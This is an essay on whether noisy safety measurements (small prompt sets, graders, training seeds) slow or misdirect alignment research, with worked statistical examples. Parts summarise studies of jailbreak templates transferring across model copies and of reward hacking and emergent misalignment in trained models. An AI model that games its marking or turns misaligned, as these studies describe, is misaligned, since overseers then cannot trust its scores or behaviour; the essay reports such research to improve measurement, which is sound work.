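# Does noisy measurement misdirect alignment research more than it slows it down?

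## What is the difference between slowing research and misdirecting it?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it consists of comparing methods. Researchers train a language model in two or more ways, run the same test on each version, and continue with whichever version scored best. The tests are often small, so the scores depend partly on luck. This may slow research, if it only delays researchers for a while, or misdirect it, if they choose the wrong method and stay with it.

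Suppose a lab has two ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. After method A, the model answers 20% of the harmful requests that users might make, and after method B it answers 25%. A is better, but nobody at the lab knows these figures. The lab has only a test of 150 harmful prompts, which is within the usual range. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) gives that range as 100 to 500. With 150 prompts per method, and treating each answer as an independent draw, B will score better than A about one time in seven. Suppose that happens here, and the model trained with A answers 35 of the prompts while the model trained with B answers 32.

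Suppose a colleague distrusts a gap of three prompts and writes 150 new ones the following week. A has about a six in seven chance of giving fewer harmful answers this time, and it does, with 29 against B's 38. Over both tests, A has 64 and B has 70. The margin is still small, and a careful lab would want more prompts, but the second test has begun to correct the error. The mistake has taken up a week or two and some computing time.

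Or suppose that the lab publishes straight away. Two doctoral students build refinements on B, a funder pays for a larger version, and other groups download the code for B because it is the code available. Nobody runs A again, since A lost. After a year of tuning, B lets through only 15% of harmful requests, which makes it better than A was at the time of the test. Rerunning the old comparison would now correctly favour B, but it would not show what a year's work on A might have produced.

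The methods, the test and the unlucky draw are the same in both stories. Only what people did afterwards differs.

### Noise, bias and validity

Noise is random error that would average out if someone repeated the same measurement independently. For example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same further training of a small Llama model on the same data several times, changing only the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on those choices.

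Bias is error that stays the same however often one repeats the measurement. Safety researchers often use another language model, known as a judge, to grade a model's outputs, and judges have biases. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that adding an apology to an unsafe text can lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. A training method that happened to make models apologetic would get an inflated safety score from such a judge, however often researchers repeated the test.

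A measurement is valid if it tracks the property it stands for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and objected that researchers treat refusal rates as real-world outcomes. In the real chats they used, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common as requests about self-harm. Two models with the same average refusal rate could therefore produce very different amounts of harmful material in use, and measuring the average more precisely would not reveal the difference.

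(Usage varies. Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, file systematic error under validity and random error under reliability. It helps to keep bias and validity apart, because a refusal rate can be free of bias as a refusal rate and still be a poor stand-in for safety.)

Bias and poor validity can clearly misdirect research. If a judge scores apologetic responses too highly, more gradings by that judge make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. When the problem is noise, more of the same evidence should help, but whether it does in a field with limited money and patience is debatable.

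Repeating a measurement averages out only the noise that is independent between repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise in a model's answers to the same question from the noise due to which questions ended up on the test. Rerunning a model on the same 150 prompts reduces only the noise in its answers. If a whole field shares one set of prompts, the error from that selection acts like a bias in everyone's results until somebody writes new prompts.

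### Seeds and held-out tests

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, so researchers can repeat a run with a new seed and see how much the result changes. Many comparisons skip this step. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) openly reports that the project had been ranking training recipes on the untested assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score.

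It also matters which stage of training is repeated with a new seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 91 attack templates, which are prewritten prompts meant to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards, and measured how often the best template against one model was also the best against a near-copy. When the copy differed only in the seed used for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to refuse, the same template was best in 67% of pairs. The figure fell to 27% when the copy came from a new pretraining run, the long first stage on general text. A team that repeated only post-training would therefore greatly overestimate how likely its best template is to remain the best after a new pretraining run.

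Researchers usually leave out repeat runs because they cost money. *SHARD* (2026), a safety training method, did not retrain every model from several seeds because it was too expensive. Instead, it kept the trained models fixed and drew five answers to each of 50 prompts from two of them, acknowledging that this does not replace retraining. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety training methods over three seeds, though on only one of its three models. The gap between the methods on the core safety measures was ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds, but *DACE* concluded that any ordering of the two on following instructions or complying with harmless requests was noise. So noise can determine which of two methods ranks higher on some measures while being very unlikely to change their ranking on others.

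Selection also biases scores. The winning candidate's score on the selection set, the test items used to choose it, partly reflects good luck that helped it win. A held-out set of items that nobody used for choosing gives an unbiased score for the winner. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use this design in *SOTA or Luck?* to check language model leaderboards, ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Chang and colleagues do the same with sampled answers, using one half to pick the prompts that break a model and the other half to measure, so that the same luck cannot recur.

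A held-out set corrects the score, but it may not correct the choice between A and B. If the lab in the example had tested only B on fresh prompts, it would have learned that B lets through about 25% of harmful requests. It would still have had no reason to go back to A unless it also tested A on fresh prompts.

### Delay and misdirection

Noise in a table of results does no harm until someone acts on it. They might adopt the worse method, drop the better one, or spend another month measuring when the existing evidence already pointed the right way. Noiseless evidence would have prevented all of these choices. A wrong choice therefore can't be what distinguishes misdirecting research from slowing it, since the lab that wrote new prompts also believed in B for a week.

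The difference is whether further research corrects the choice of method. Delay is the extra time or measurement needed to reach the choice that noiseless evidence would have given at once. Misdirection is effort that moves to a worse method because of chance results and does not return with further research of the same standard. The standard has to stay the same because a test a hundred times larger would correct almost any mistake. If the field needs such a test to return to the better method, and its ordinary papers would never have brought it back, then noise misdirected it.

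An alternative measure adds up all the effort that went to inferior methods, whether or not the field eventually settled on the right one. Both measures have names in the mathematics of "bandit" problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines, where each try returns a noisy reward. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) defines simple regret as the average payoff of the best option minus that of the option recommended at the end. Cumulative regret is the same kind of shortfall summed over every try. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out that a poor choice at any step before the last adds nothing to simple regret.

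Judging fields by their final choice can rank them in the opposite order from judging them by cumulative regret. Suppose two fields each run 100 equal projects, and A is five percentage points better than B. The first field puts 60 projects into B, discovers the mistake, and puts the other 40 into A. Its final choice is right, so it was only delayed, but its cumulative regret is 60 times 5, or 300. The second field puts 90 projects into A before an unlucky result moves it to B, where it puts the last 10 and stays. Noise misdirected that field, but its cumulative regret is 50, one-sixth of the delayed field's.

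A strategy also cannot minimize both its losses along the way and its expected loss at the end. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports a lower bound on simple regret of exp(−C·R), where R is the expected cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. The less a strategy loses along the way, the higher its minimum expected loss at the end, because a field that rarely spends anything on the option that looks worse learns very little about it.

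Which measure to prefer depends partly on how long the research has left to run. If the field has decades, sixty wasted projects matter much less than its final choice, but if it has only a few years, they may be most of the work it ever does. Some alignment researchers think they have only a few years. Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that superintelligence might arrive within that time. If it does, a correction that takes ten years will come too late to help.

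### What a research priority is

Research effort can be counted in staff, grants, computing power and follow-up papers, and a research priority is, in practice, an approach that gets them. Official lists are a weaker guide. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list drawn up by experts, includes better measurement of AI risk among its research areas, on the grounds that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. But measurement is a priority in practice only when people are working on it.

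Such decisions can be large and quick. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after the two organisations first spoke. It committed $108 million outright and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the smaller end, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service and lists research directions the company finds promising. Teams also change priorities without a grant. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind group moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely towards work that it can check on today's models.

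Counts of papers and staff also indicate where research effort goes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into readable concepts, and six on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that the truth comes out. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do the routine work of adjusting models by optimising their outputs. These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and one researcher whose work was covered complained that a section contained invented titles.

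Noise can only misdirect research that responds to scores, and some research doesn't. Resolution, for example, justified its programme partly by arguing that theory has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing". Whether or not that argument is right, it did not come from a benchmark result inflated by noise.

### Two expectations

The economist Milton Friedman is the usual source for the view that weak evidence only slows research. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, observed that economists seldom get a decisive experiment, and that this makes the weeding-out of failed hypotheses "slow and difficult". Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, read this as the claim that poor evidence slows the removal of false theories without preventing it, and they built a model in which that claim can fail. Friedman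 was gloomier than their summary, adding that bad hypotheses "are always cropping up again", but he still saw the problem as how long agreement takes.

Beyer and colleagues, writing about safety tests, also describe the harm from noisy measurement as slower progress. But they present an argument for worrying less about it, because machine learning has advanced despite flawed metrics and a small test is enough when the effect is large. For example, fifty prompts were enough to show that one family of attacks works very well.

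One might instead expect effort to follow apparent winners. Xu and colleagues warn that organisations, researchers and funders act on rankings whose leaders may be there by luck, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence which research gets attention and money. This alone would not misdirect research. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 of 173 models, and if those 13 are about equally good, backing the wrong one does almost no harm. Lasting harm occurs only if the method passed over is better by enough to matter and continues to be passed over.

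The disagreement is about what happens to method A after its bad result. On Friedman's view, somebody eventually tries it again, perhaps only out of stubbornness, and the evidence slowly shifts in its favor. But if money and staff have already moved to B, there may be nobody left with a reason to retest A.

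## How noisy are the measurements that alignment research relies on?

Tests in alignment research are usually precise enough to separate a good method from a bad one, but they are often too noisy to rank two methods that differ by a few percentage points. Errors come from the choice of test prompts, randomness in the model's answers, the grader, details of the set-up, and the training seed. Adding more prompts reduces only some of these errors.

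### The choice of prompts

A lab that happens to pick requests its model refuses easily will measure a failure rate that is too low. Adding prompts reduces this noise, but halving the typical error takes four times as many prompts.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts. A 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Some of the studies they cite used only 40 or 50 prompts.

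Comparing two methods is harder, because both scores contain errors. Suppose method A's true failure rate is 45%, method B's is 50%, and a lab tests each on a separate set of 150 prompts. The typical chance error in the difference between their scores (its standard error) is √(0.45 × 0.55/150 + 0.50 × 0.50/150), or 5.8 percentage points. The true gap is 5 points, so the lab ranks the methods in the wrong order about 19% of the time, counting a tie as half a wrong ranking. Luck matters even more when a lab picks the best of many methods.

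A common standard for a reliable comparison is 80% power at the 5% level, which means the test would detect the real gap four times out of five and would find a gap where none exists one time in twenty. Telling 45% from 50% at this standard takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50)/0.05², or about 1,560 prompts per method. With 150 prompts per method, the power is about 14%. Larger gaps take far fewer prompts to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 25% from 50% takes only about 55 prompts per method.

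The lab can compare the two methods more precisely by testing both on the same prompts. Some requests are hard for almost any model to refuse, and if B's test happens to contain more of them, B looks worse than it is. When A and B are tested on the same prompts, this luck affects both and partly cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sharing the questions typically halves the variance. With that reduction, 150 shared prompts would put A and B in the wrong order about 11% of the time, and 80% power would take about 780 prompts. The finding comes from tests with right and wrong answers, such as maths and coding, so it may not hold exactly for refusals.

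Even 780 prompts is more than most safety tests have. Beyer and colleagues grant that there are practical reasons for this. The most demanding tests query a model hundreds of thousands of times per prompt, and small tests let academic groups try out ideas quickly. Careful selection can also make up for having few questions. For example, 100 well-chosen questions can closely approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with over 15,000. But when every paper picks its own small subset, some of the saving is lost because later researchers must rerun the older methods on a new subset to compare them fairly.

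### Randomness in the answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, 20 times each. The runs differed in seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable word, the verdict varied between runs on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the hardware and inconsistent grading.

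This instability matters less for comparing methods than these figures suggest. A prompt counts as unstable if even one verdict in 20 differs, and over hundreds of prompts, changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. The 19% in the example above already includes this randomness, since each prompt got only one answer.

A lab can reduce the noise from randomness in a model's answers by using more prompts or by sampling several answers to each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* considers two models that each solve about half of 164 coding problems. If the analysis ignores that both models were tested on the same problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Accounting for the shared problems lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

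An easier way to reduce the noise is to set the temperature to zero, as Beyer and colleagues report that most tests of resistance to misuse do. The score then barely changes between repeats, but it becomes a biased measure of how the model behaves in ordinary use. People mostly use chatbots at higher temperatures, where a model that always refused in the test may comply some of the time.

### The grader

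The grader, or judge, makes some of its errors at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in one set of graders' scores was noise within the same question. These errors average out over many prompts, but they make real differences look smaller. If a grader mislabels one answer in ten at random, method A's true failure rate of 45% is measured as 46%, while method B's is still measured as 50%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, so detecting it takes about 2,450 prompts per method instead of 1,560.

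Graders also differ in how strict they are. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in average scores on one chat benchmark to these differences when a single grader marks one answer per question. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three graders mark 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Adding prompts does not reduce this error. Messing points out that it makes the usual error bars more misleading, because they shrink around a figure that may be wrong.

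An overly strict grader does little harm to a comparison of two methods if it raises both failure rates equally, but it distorts the comparison if it is stricter with one method than the other. Beyer and colleagues found an example in OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated grader rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and about 79% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Human graders, whose results OpenAI also reported, put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The automated grader had underrated Claude by about 11 points and o1 by less than 5. Testing more prompts would not have corrected this difference, and would have made the exaggerated gap look more certain.

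(These calculations treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. If the overlap halves the variance, as in the coding and maths tests, the 38% falls to about 22%, which is still far from convincing. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall conclusion holds up because it also rests on larger internal tests.)

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out how much this kind of favouritism limits a test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. If V is the variance due to real differences and F is the variance due to a grader favouring some models over others, reliability with one grader approaches a limit of V/(V + F) as the number of test items grows. Averaging over several graders raises this limit because it divides F by their number.

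Anand estimated this ceiling from 350,000 gradings on general chat benchmarks, which do not measure safety. On MT-Bench, one of the best known, the ceiling was 0.60 for nine graders, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for the six current models among them. It rose to 0.99 when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately. But in that format, a model's answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when the grader saw them first, so a lab has to show each pair in both orders.

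The wording of the grader's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each version to the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. One version rated GLM-5 as less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% harmful against 5.8%), and another reversed their order (15.0% against 16.8%). But every version rated DeepSeek V3 least safe. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so it is unclear which version was most accurate.

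Messing, by contrast, found that wording by itself explained less than 0.5% of the variance. The two results may be compatible. Messing attributes a further 12.4% to differences in how graders respond to particular wordings. Zhang's main experiment used only one grader, so it could not separate those differences from a general effect of wording.

A grader's reliability also depends on the subject. In Zhang's data, wording mattered by far the most for copyright requests, where what counts as harm is debatable. Larsen's models were also least consistent on copyright. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising violent content.

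Grading problems can be severe in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers often have a grader score each answer for alignment and count those beyond a cut-off as misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the grader used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Earlier research had found that insecure code causes much less misalignment if the training data presents it as teaching material. Nadaf's models showed, if anything, the reverse, with 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on plain insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

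Larger effects in the same field are more robust. When *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cut-off between 50 and 90, the misalignment rates changed, but the difference between models before and after training kept the same pattern across all three tasks and four models. Nadaf found that blocking certain internal patterns during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, a difference that no plausible grading error would hide.

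### Implementation details

Beyer and colleagues ran the same published test on Llama 3.1 8B several times, varying details that careful researchers could reasonably set differently, such as the model's numerical precision and the conversation template. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of this spread may be chance, since each version used 100 prompts, and five independent scores on 100 prompts would typically span almost ten points. But all the versions used the same prompts, so chance probably explains less than that.

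Whether such errors are noise or bias depends on who repeats the test. A lab that reruns its own code makes the same choices and gets the same error each time, which makes the error a bias. If ten labs each write their own code, their choices differ and the errors partly average out, as noise does. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce these errors in either case. When one lab tests A and B with the same code, most of the error cancels out of the comparison, unless the set-up favors one of them.

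Some choices in test design change what the test measures. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety varied with whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own, and recommended testing both. A model may really be safer in one format than in the other, so the difference raises a question of validity as well as measurement error.

Beyer and colleagues are right that incompatible set-ups slow research, because researchers have to reproduce older methods before they can compare anything with them. But much of what Beyer and colleagues call noise is bias, which would stay the same if researchers repeated the test. For example, a grader might underrate one company's models every time. Bias like this can misdirect research as well as slow it.

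Confounds in training data can cause similar errors. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few well-behaved examples realigned a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this effect came from differences in response length in the training data, which extra test prompts would not have exposed. With the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

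### Training runs and test answers

Alignment researchers usually want to know how good a method is, and a method produces a different model each time somebody runs it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained each model five times and tested it on 440 prompts. In one case, changing only the seed moved the harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82. Five identical models would typically have spanned less than five points on a test of that size, so the nine-point range probably reflects real differences between the models, though it was the most extreme of many cases. For the training recipes in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test.

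Variation between training seeds is noise that only new training runs can average out, because adding more prompts only makes the measurement of one particular model more precise.

Suppose that the failure rates of 45% and 50% are averages, and that each training run lands above or below its method's average with a standard deviation of 4 points. Five runs would then typically span about nine points, as in that extreme case. Assuming a bell curve and fresh prompts for every run, A and B come out in the wrong order this often:

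| Training runs per method | Prompts per run | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 27% |
| 1 | 1,560 | 20% |
| 1 | unlimited | 19% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% |
| 5 | unlimited | 2% |

Five runs with 150 prompts each take 750 answers per method, less than half as many as a single run with 1,560 prompts, yet they give the wrong order less than half as often. (Training five models does, of course, usually cost far more than asking one model more questions.)

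The variation is not always this large. With a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run of each method on unlimited prompts would put the methods in the wrong order only about 4% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. They differed more often than chance would predict on one test and less often on another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several training schedules and found that the differences between them shrank as the number of test answers grew, so much of the apparent variation there came from the test. A researcher needs repeat runs to tell whether the variation is large or small in a given case.

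The number of training runs also determines how strong a statistical conclusion can be. A lab that trains one model with each of two methods and asks each model 1,000 questions has 1,000 observations of each model, but only one of each method. It should count the answers if it wants to choose between the two finished models, but the training runs if it wants to know which method to use next time. Nadaf applies similar reasoning to prompts, counting 50 answers to the same prompt as one observation because they tend to resemble each other.

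Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked, can make the model misaligned more broadly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this broader misalignment by first training a model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They ran the next stage, training on coding tasks with exploitable marking, four times with the documents and five times without. The documents seem to have made misalignment worse, as scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with them and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

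Jose and Stastny warn that the error bars in their main chart can understate the variation between runs, because the bars pool test results from all the runs. In an appendix, they therefore reduce each run to a single score and compare the four scores in one group with the five in the other. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and each split would be equally likely if the documents made no difference. In the actual split, the group of four had the four highest scores, which is the most extreme result. The probability of getting it by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.008. With only nine runs, this test could not have given a smaller probability, however large the effect.

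When two methods have three runs each, a permutation test has only 20 ways to split the six scores into two groups of three. In the most extreme result, either method could have the three highest scores, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 10%. Three seeds, the usual number in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, are therefore too few to reach the 5% level on this test. Other tests can reach it by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but three scores per method are too few to check that assumption.

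A question can stay open even after several groups have studied it if there are too few runs or the effects are too small. Jose and Stastny found that inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, largely prevented the wider misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) had found no measurable benefit. In reply to a reader's question, they agreed that low misalignment rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to say much about these experiments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports misalignment of about 4% to 12% in their models in the best cases, with high variance across seeds. When misalignment is this rare and varies this much between runs, a treatment that works could easily appear useless.

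## What does it cost to pick the top score when all methods are measured equally badly?

If a test is equally noisy for every method, the method with the top score is still the best choice. On average, it is only somewhat worse than the method a perfect test would have picked, though its score is usually much too high.

Suppose a lab tries 16 ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests. The average method produces a model that answers 45% of them, and the methods' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lab tests each method on its own set of 150 prompts, which adds chance error with a standard deviation of also about 4 points. On average, the method with the best score will have a measured failure rate of about 35% and a true failure rate of about 40%. A test without noise would have found a method with a true rate of about 38%.

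### Sixteen methods and one noisy test

These figures come from a simple model. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality across methods and e the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is independent of quality, the scores have variance s² + e², and the test's reliability is h² = s²/(s² + e²). In the example s and e are equal, so the reliability is one half.

Let K be the number of methods, and let k be the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. On average, the top score exceeds the average score by k·√(s² + e²). Only a fraction h² of that lead is real, so the winner's expected true quality exceeds the average by h²·k·√(s² + e²) = h·s·k. A noiseless test would give a lead of s·k, so a lab that picks the top score gets a fraction h of the available gain.

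With 16 methods, k is about 1.77. If e = s, the winner scores 2.50s above average and is really worth 1.25s, while a noiseless choice would be worth 1.77s. The winner's lead is exaggerated twofold, yet the lab keeps 71% of the possible gain. Other amounts of noise give these results:

| Noise (e) | Reliability (h²) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Share of possible gain kept |
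|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.77s | 1.77s | 100% |
| 0.5s | 0.8 | 1.97s | 1.58s | 89% |
| s | 0.5 | 2.50s | 1.25s | 71% |
| 2s | 0.2 | 3.95s | 0.79s | 45% |
| 3s | 0.1 | 5.58s | 0.56s | 32% |

The noisiest test gives the highest winning score, but the winning method is worse on average than the one chosen with a less noisy test. Variation between training runs can easily move a lab down this table. If runs of the same method also vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total noise in the example rises to 5.7 points, the reliability drops to a third, and the lab keeps 58% of the gain.

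The top scorer remains the best bet because correcting for the noise, which is called shrinkage, pulls every method's score towards the average by the same proportion and so leaves the order unchanged. When the reliability is one half, a method that scored 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, and one that scored 8 points above is probably about 4 points better.

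A test that is half noise still preserves 71% of the gain because most of the wrong choices are between methods of similar quality, where a mistake loses little. With two methods and e = s, for example, the lab picks the worse one a quarter of the time. If those mistakes were as large as the successes, the lab would keep only half of the possible gain (three quarters minus one quarter). It actually keeps 71%. The share is the same with 16 methods because it does not depend on the number of methods.

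Trying more methods raises the winner's true quality, even when the test is poor, but it also increases the amount by which the winner's score overstates that quality. With 100 methods, k is about 2.51, so if e = s the winner's score averages 3.55s and its true quality averages 1.77s. A perfect test of 16 methods would produce a winner of the same true quality on average.

All of this assumes that the noise is equally large for every method and that the lab had no reason to expect some methods to do better than others. Suppose one method belongs to a family whose members usually fail on 49% of requests. The lab should shrink its score towards 49%, so if it scores 37%, the best guess of its true failure rate is 43%. An ordinary method that scores 39% has a best guess of 42%, so it is the better choice despite its worse score. The order can also change if some methods have noisier scores than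 others, or if the noise has heavy tails.

### Believing a false score and choosing a worse method

The winner's curse is named for auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a term that Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Gelman, a statistician, stresses that people subject to the curse choose sensibly but then expect too much of what they chose.

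Believing a false score and choosing a worse method are separate harms, and they can move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for both. They consider three options with evenly spaced true values, where each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the three are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, although no choice could be wrong. If neighbouring options differ by 1, the overestimate is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. With gaps of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The paper on overoptimism had itself been too optimistic. Because of a mistake in the simulation, it put the overestimate for gaps of 1 at only 0.22.)

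The overestimate is therefore greatest when the choice matters least. With two methods, however, the average loss from wrong choices peaks at about 0.24e, when the true gap D is slightly larger than e. This loss is D multiplied by the chance of picking the worse method, or D·Φ(−D/(e√2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. It is small when the gap is tiny, because the frequent mistakes each lose little, and when the gap is large, because mistakes are rare.

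With 150 prompts per method, e is about 4 points, so the average loss from choosing between two methods cannot be much more than 1 point. The earlier comparison of methods with failure rates of 45% and 50% is close to this worst case. The lab picks the worse method 19% of the time and loses 5 points when it does, for an average loss of 0.95 points, though an unlucky lab loses all 5. This average reflects the methods' quality at the time of the test and leaves out whatever later work on the rejected method would have added.

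A false score can do more damage when somebody compares it with a fixed standard. Suppose the lab with 16 methods will pay for a much larger training run if the best of them fails on fewer than 36% of requests, and will otherwise spend the money on a different approach to safety. The winner scores 35%, so the lab pays for the training run. The lab picked the right method out of the 16, but that method's true failure rate is probably about 40%, and if the lab had known this, it would have spent the money on the other approach.

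Shrinkage would have prevented this. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine each estimate with prior expectations using Bayes' rule and then choose based on the revised estimates. One reader objected in the comments that this would seldom change which option people pick, and that it is mainly useful for budgeting for a lower result. The reader is right when the options have equal noise and equal prior expectations, but budgets also determine which research goes ahead.

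A lab that has tested many similar methods can roughly estimate its prior expectations from the scores themselves. In the example, the 16 scores have a variance of about 32 and the noise has a variance of about 16, so real differences account for the other 16 and each score should move halfway toward their average. This estimate is imprecise with only 16 methods, and a lab that has tested three can hardly make it at all.

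The alternative is to test the winner again on held-out prompts. This works if the winner's extra points came from noise, but it doesn't remove bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers that reported gains from using data to choose policies. In all but two, the researchers had estimated the gain with a model that predicted what would have happened under other decisions. Some had used half their data to choose a policy and the other half to evaluate it.

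Bastani and colleagues tested this practice on a simulated version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that researchers had reported for real data. They also show mathematically that splitting the data cannot fix the problem when the predictive models on both halves share a bias, because the bias in the first model affects which policy is chosen and the same bias in the second model then inflates that policy's estimated gain.

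Benchmark scores are simpler because a lab can run every method on every prompt and doesn't have to guess how a method would have scored. Splitting the prompts therefore corrects for luck in the choice of prompts, but not for a grader's bias towards one method.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) includes this kind of error in its formula for the overstatement, k·√(V(1 − h²)), where V is the variance of all the error in a score, including any lasting preference a grader has for particular methods. If noise is the only error, the formula gives the 1.25s in the example. Using more graders helps only to the extent that their preferences differ. When Arbuzov simulated a leaderboard of 20 models, adding graders reduced the winner's overstatement only to a certain level, because all the graders shared the remaining preferences.

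### False successes

Many papers ask whether a new method beats the old one by a statistically significant margin, instead of ranking a set of methods. This avoids some wrong choices, but testing many methods creates multiple comparisons. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty useless methods passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. (This treats the twenty tests as independent. If they all use the same measurement of the old method, an unlucky draw for the old method can make several useless ones pass at once.)

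A lab can reduce the chance of any false success to about 5% by using a significance threshold of 0.25% for each of the twenty tests, but it will then miss many more real improvements. With 150 prompts per method, the chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 45% would fall from about 14% to less than 2%.

How many of the successes are real also depends on how many of the ideas were any good. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of positive findings that are true:

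(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false ideas among those tested, 1 − β is the power, and α is the chance that a false idea passes. Suppose a field tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. At the 5% level, 45 of the 900 ideas that don't work will pass. If the power is 80%, 80 of the working ideas will pass too, so 64% of the ideas that pass actually work. If the power is 20%, only 20 working ideas pass, and the share falls to 31%. At the 14% power of the 150-prompt test, it is 24%.

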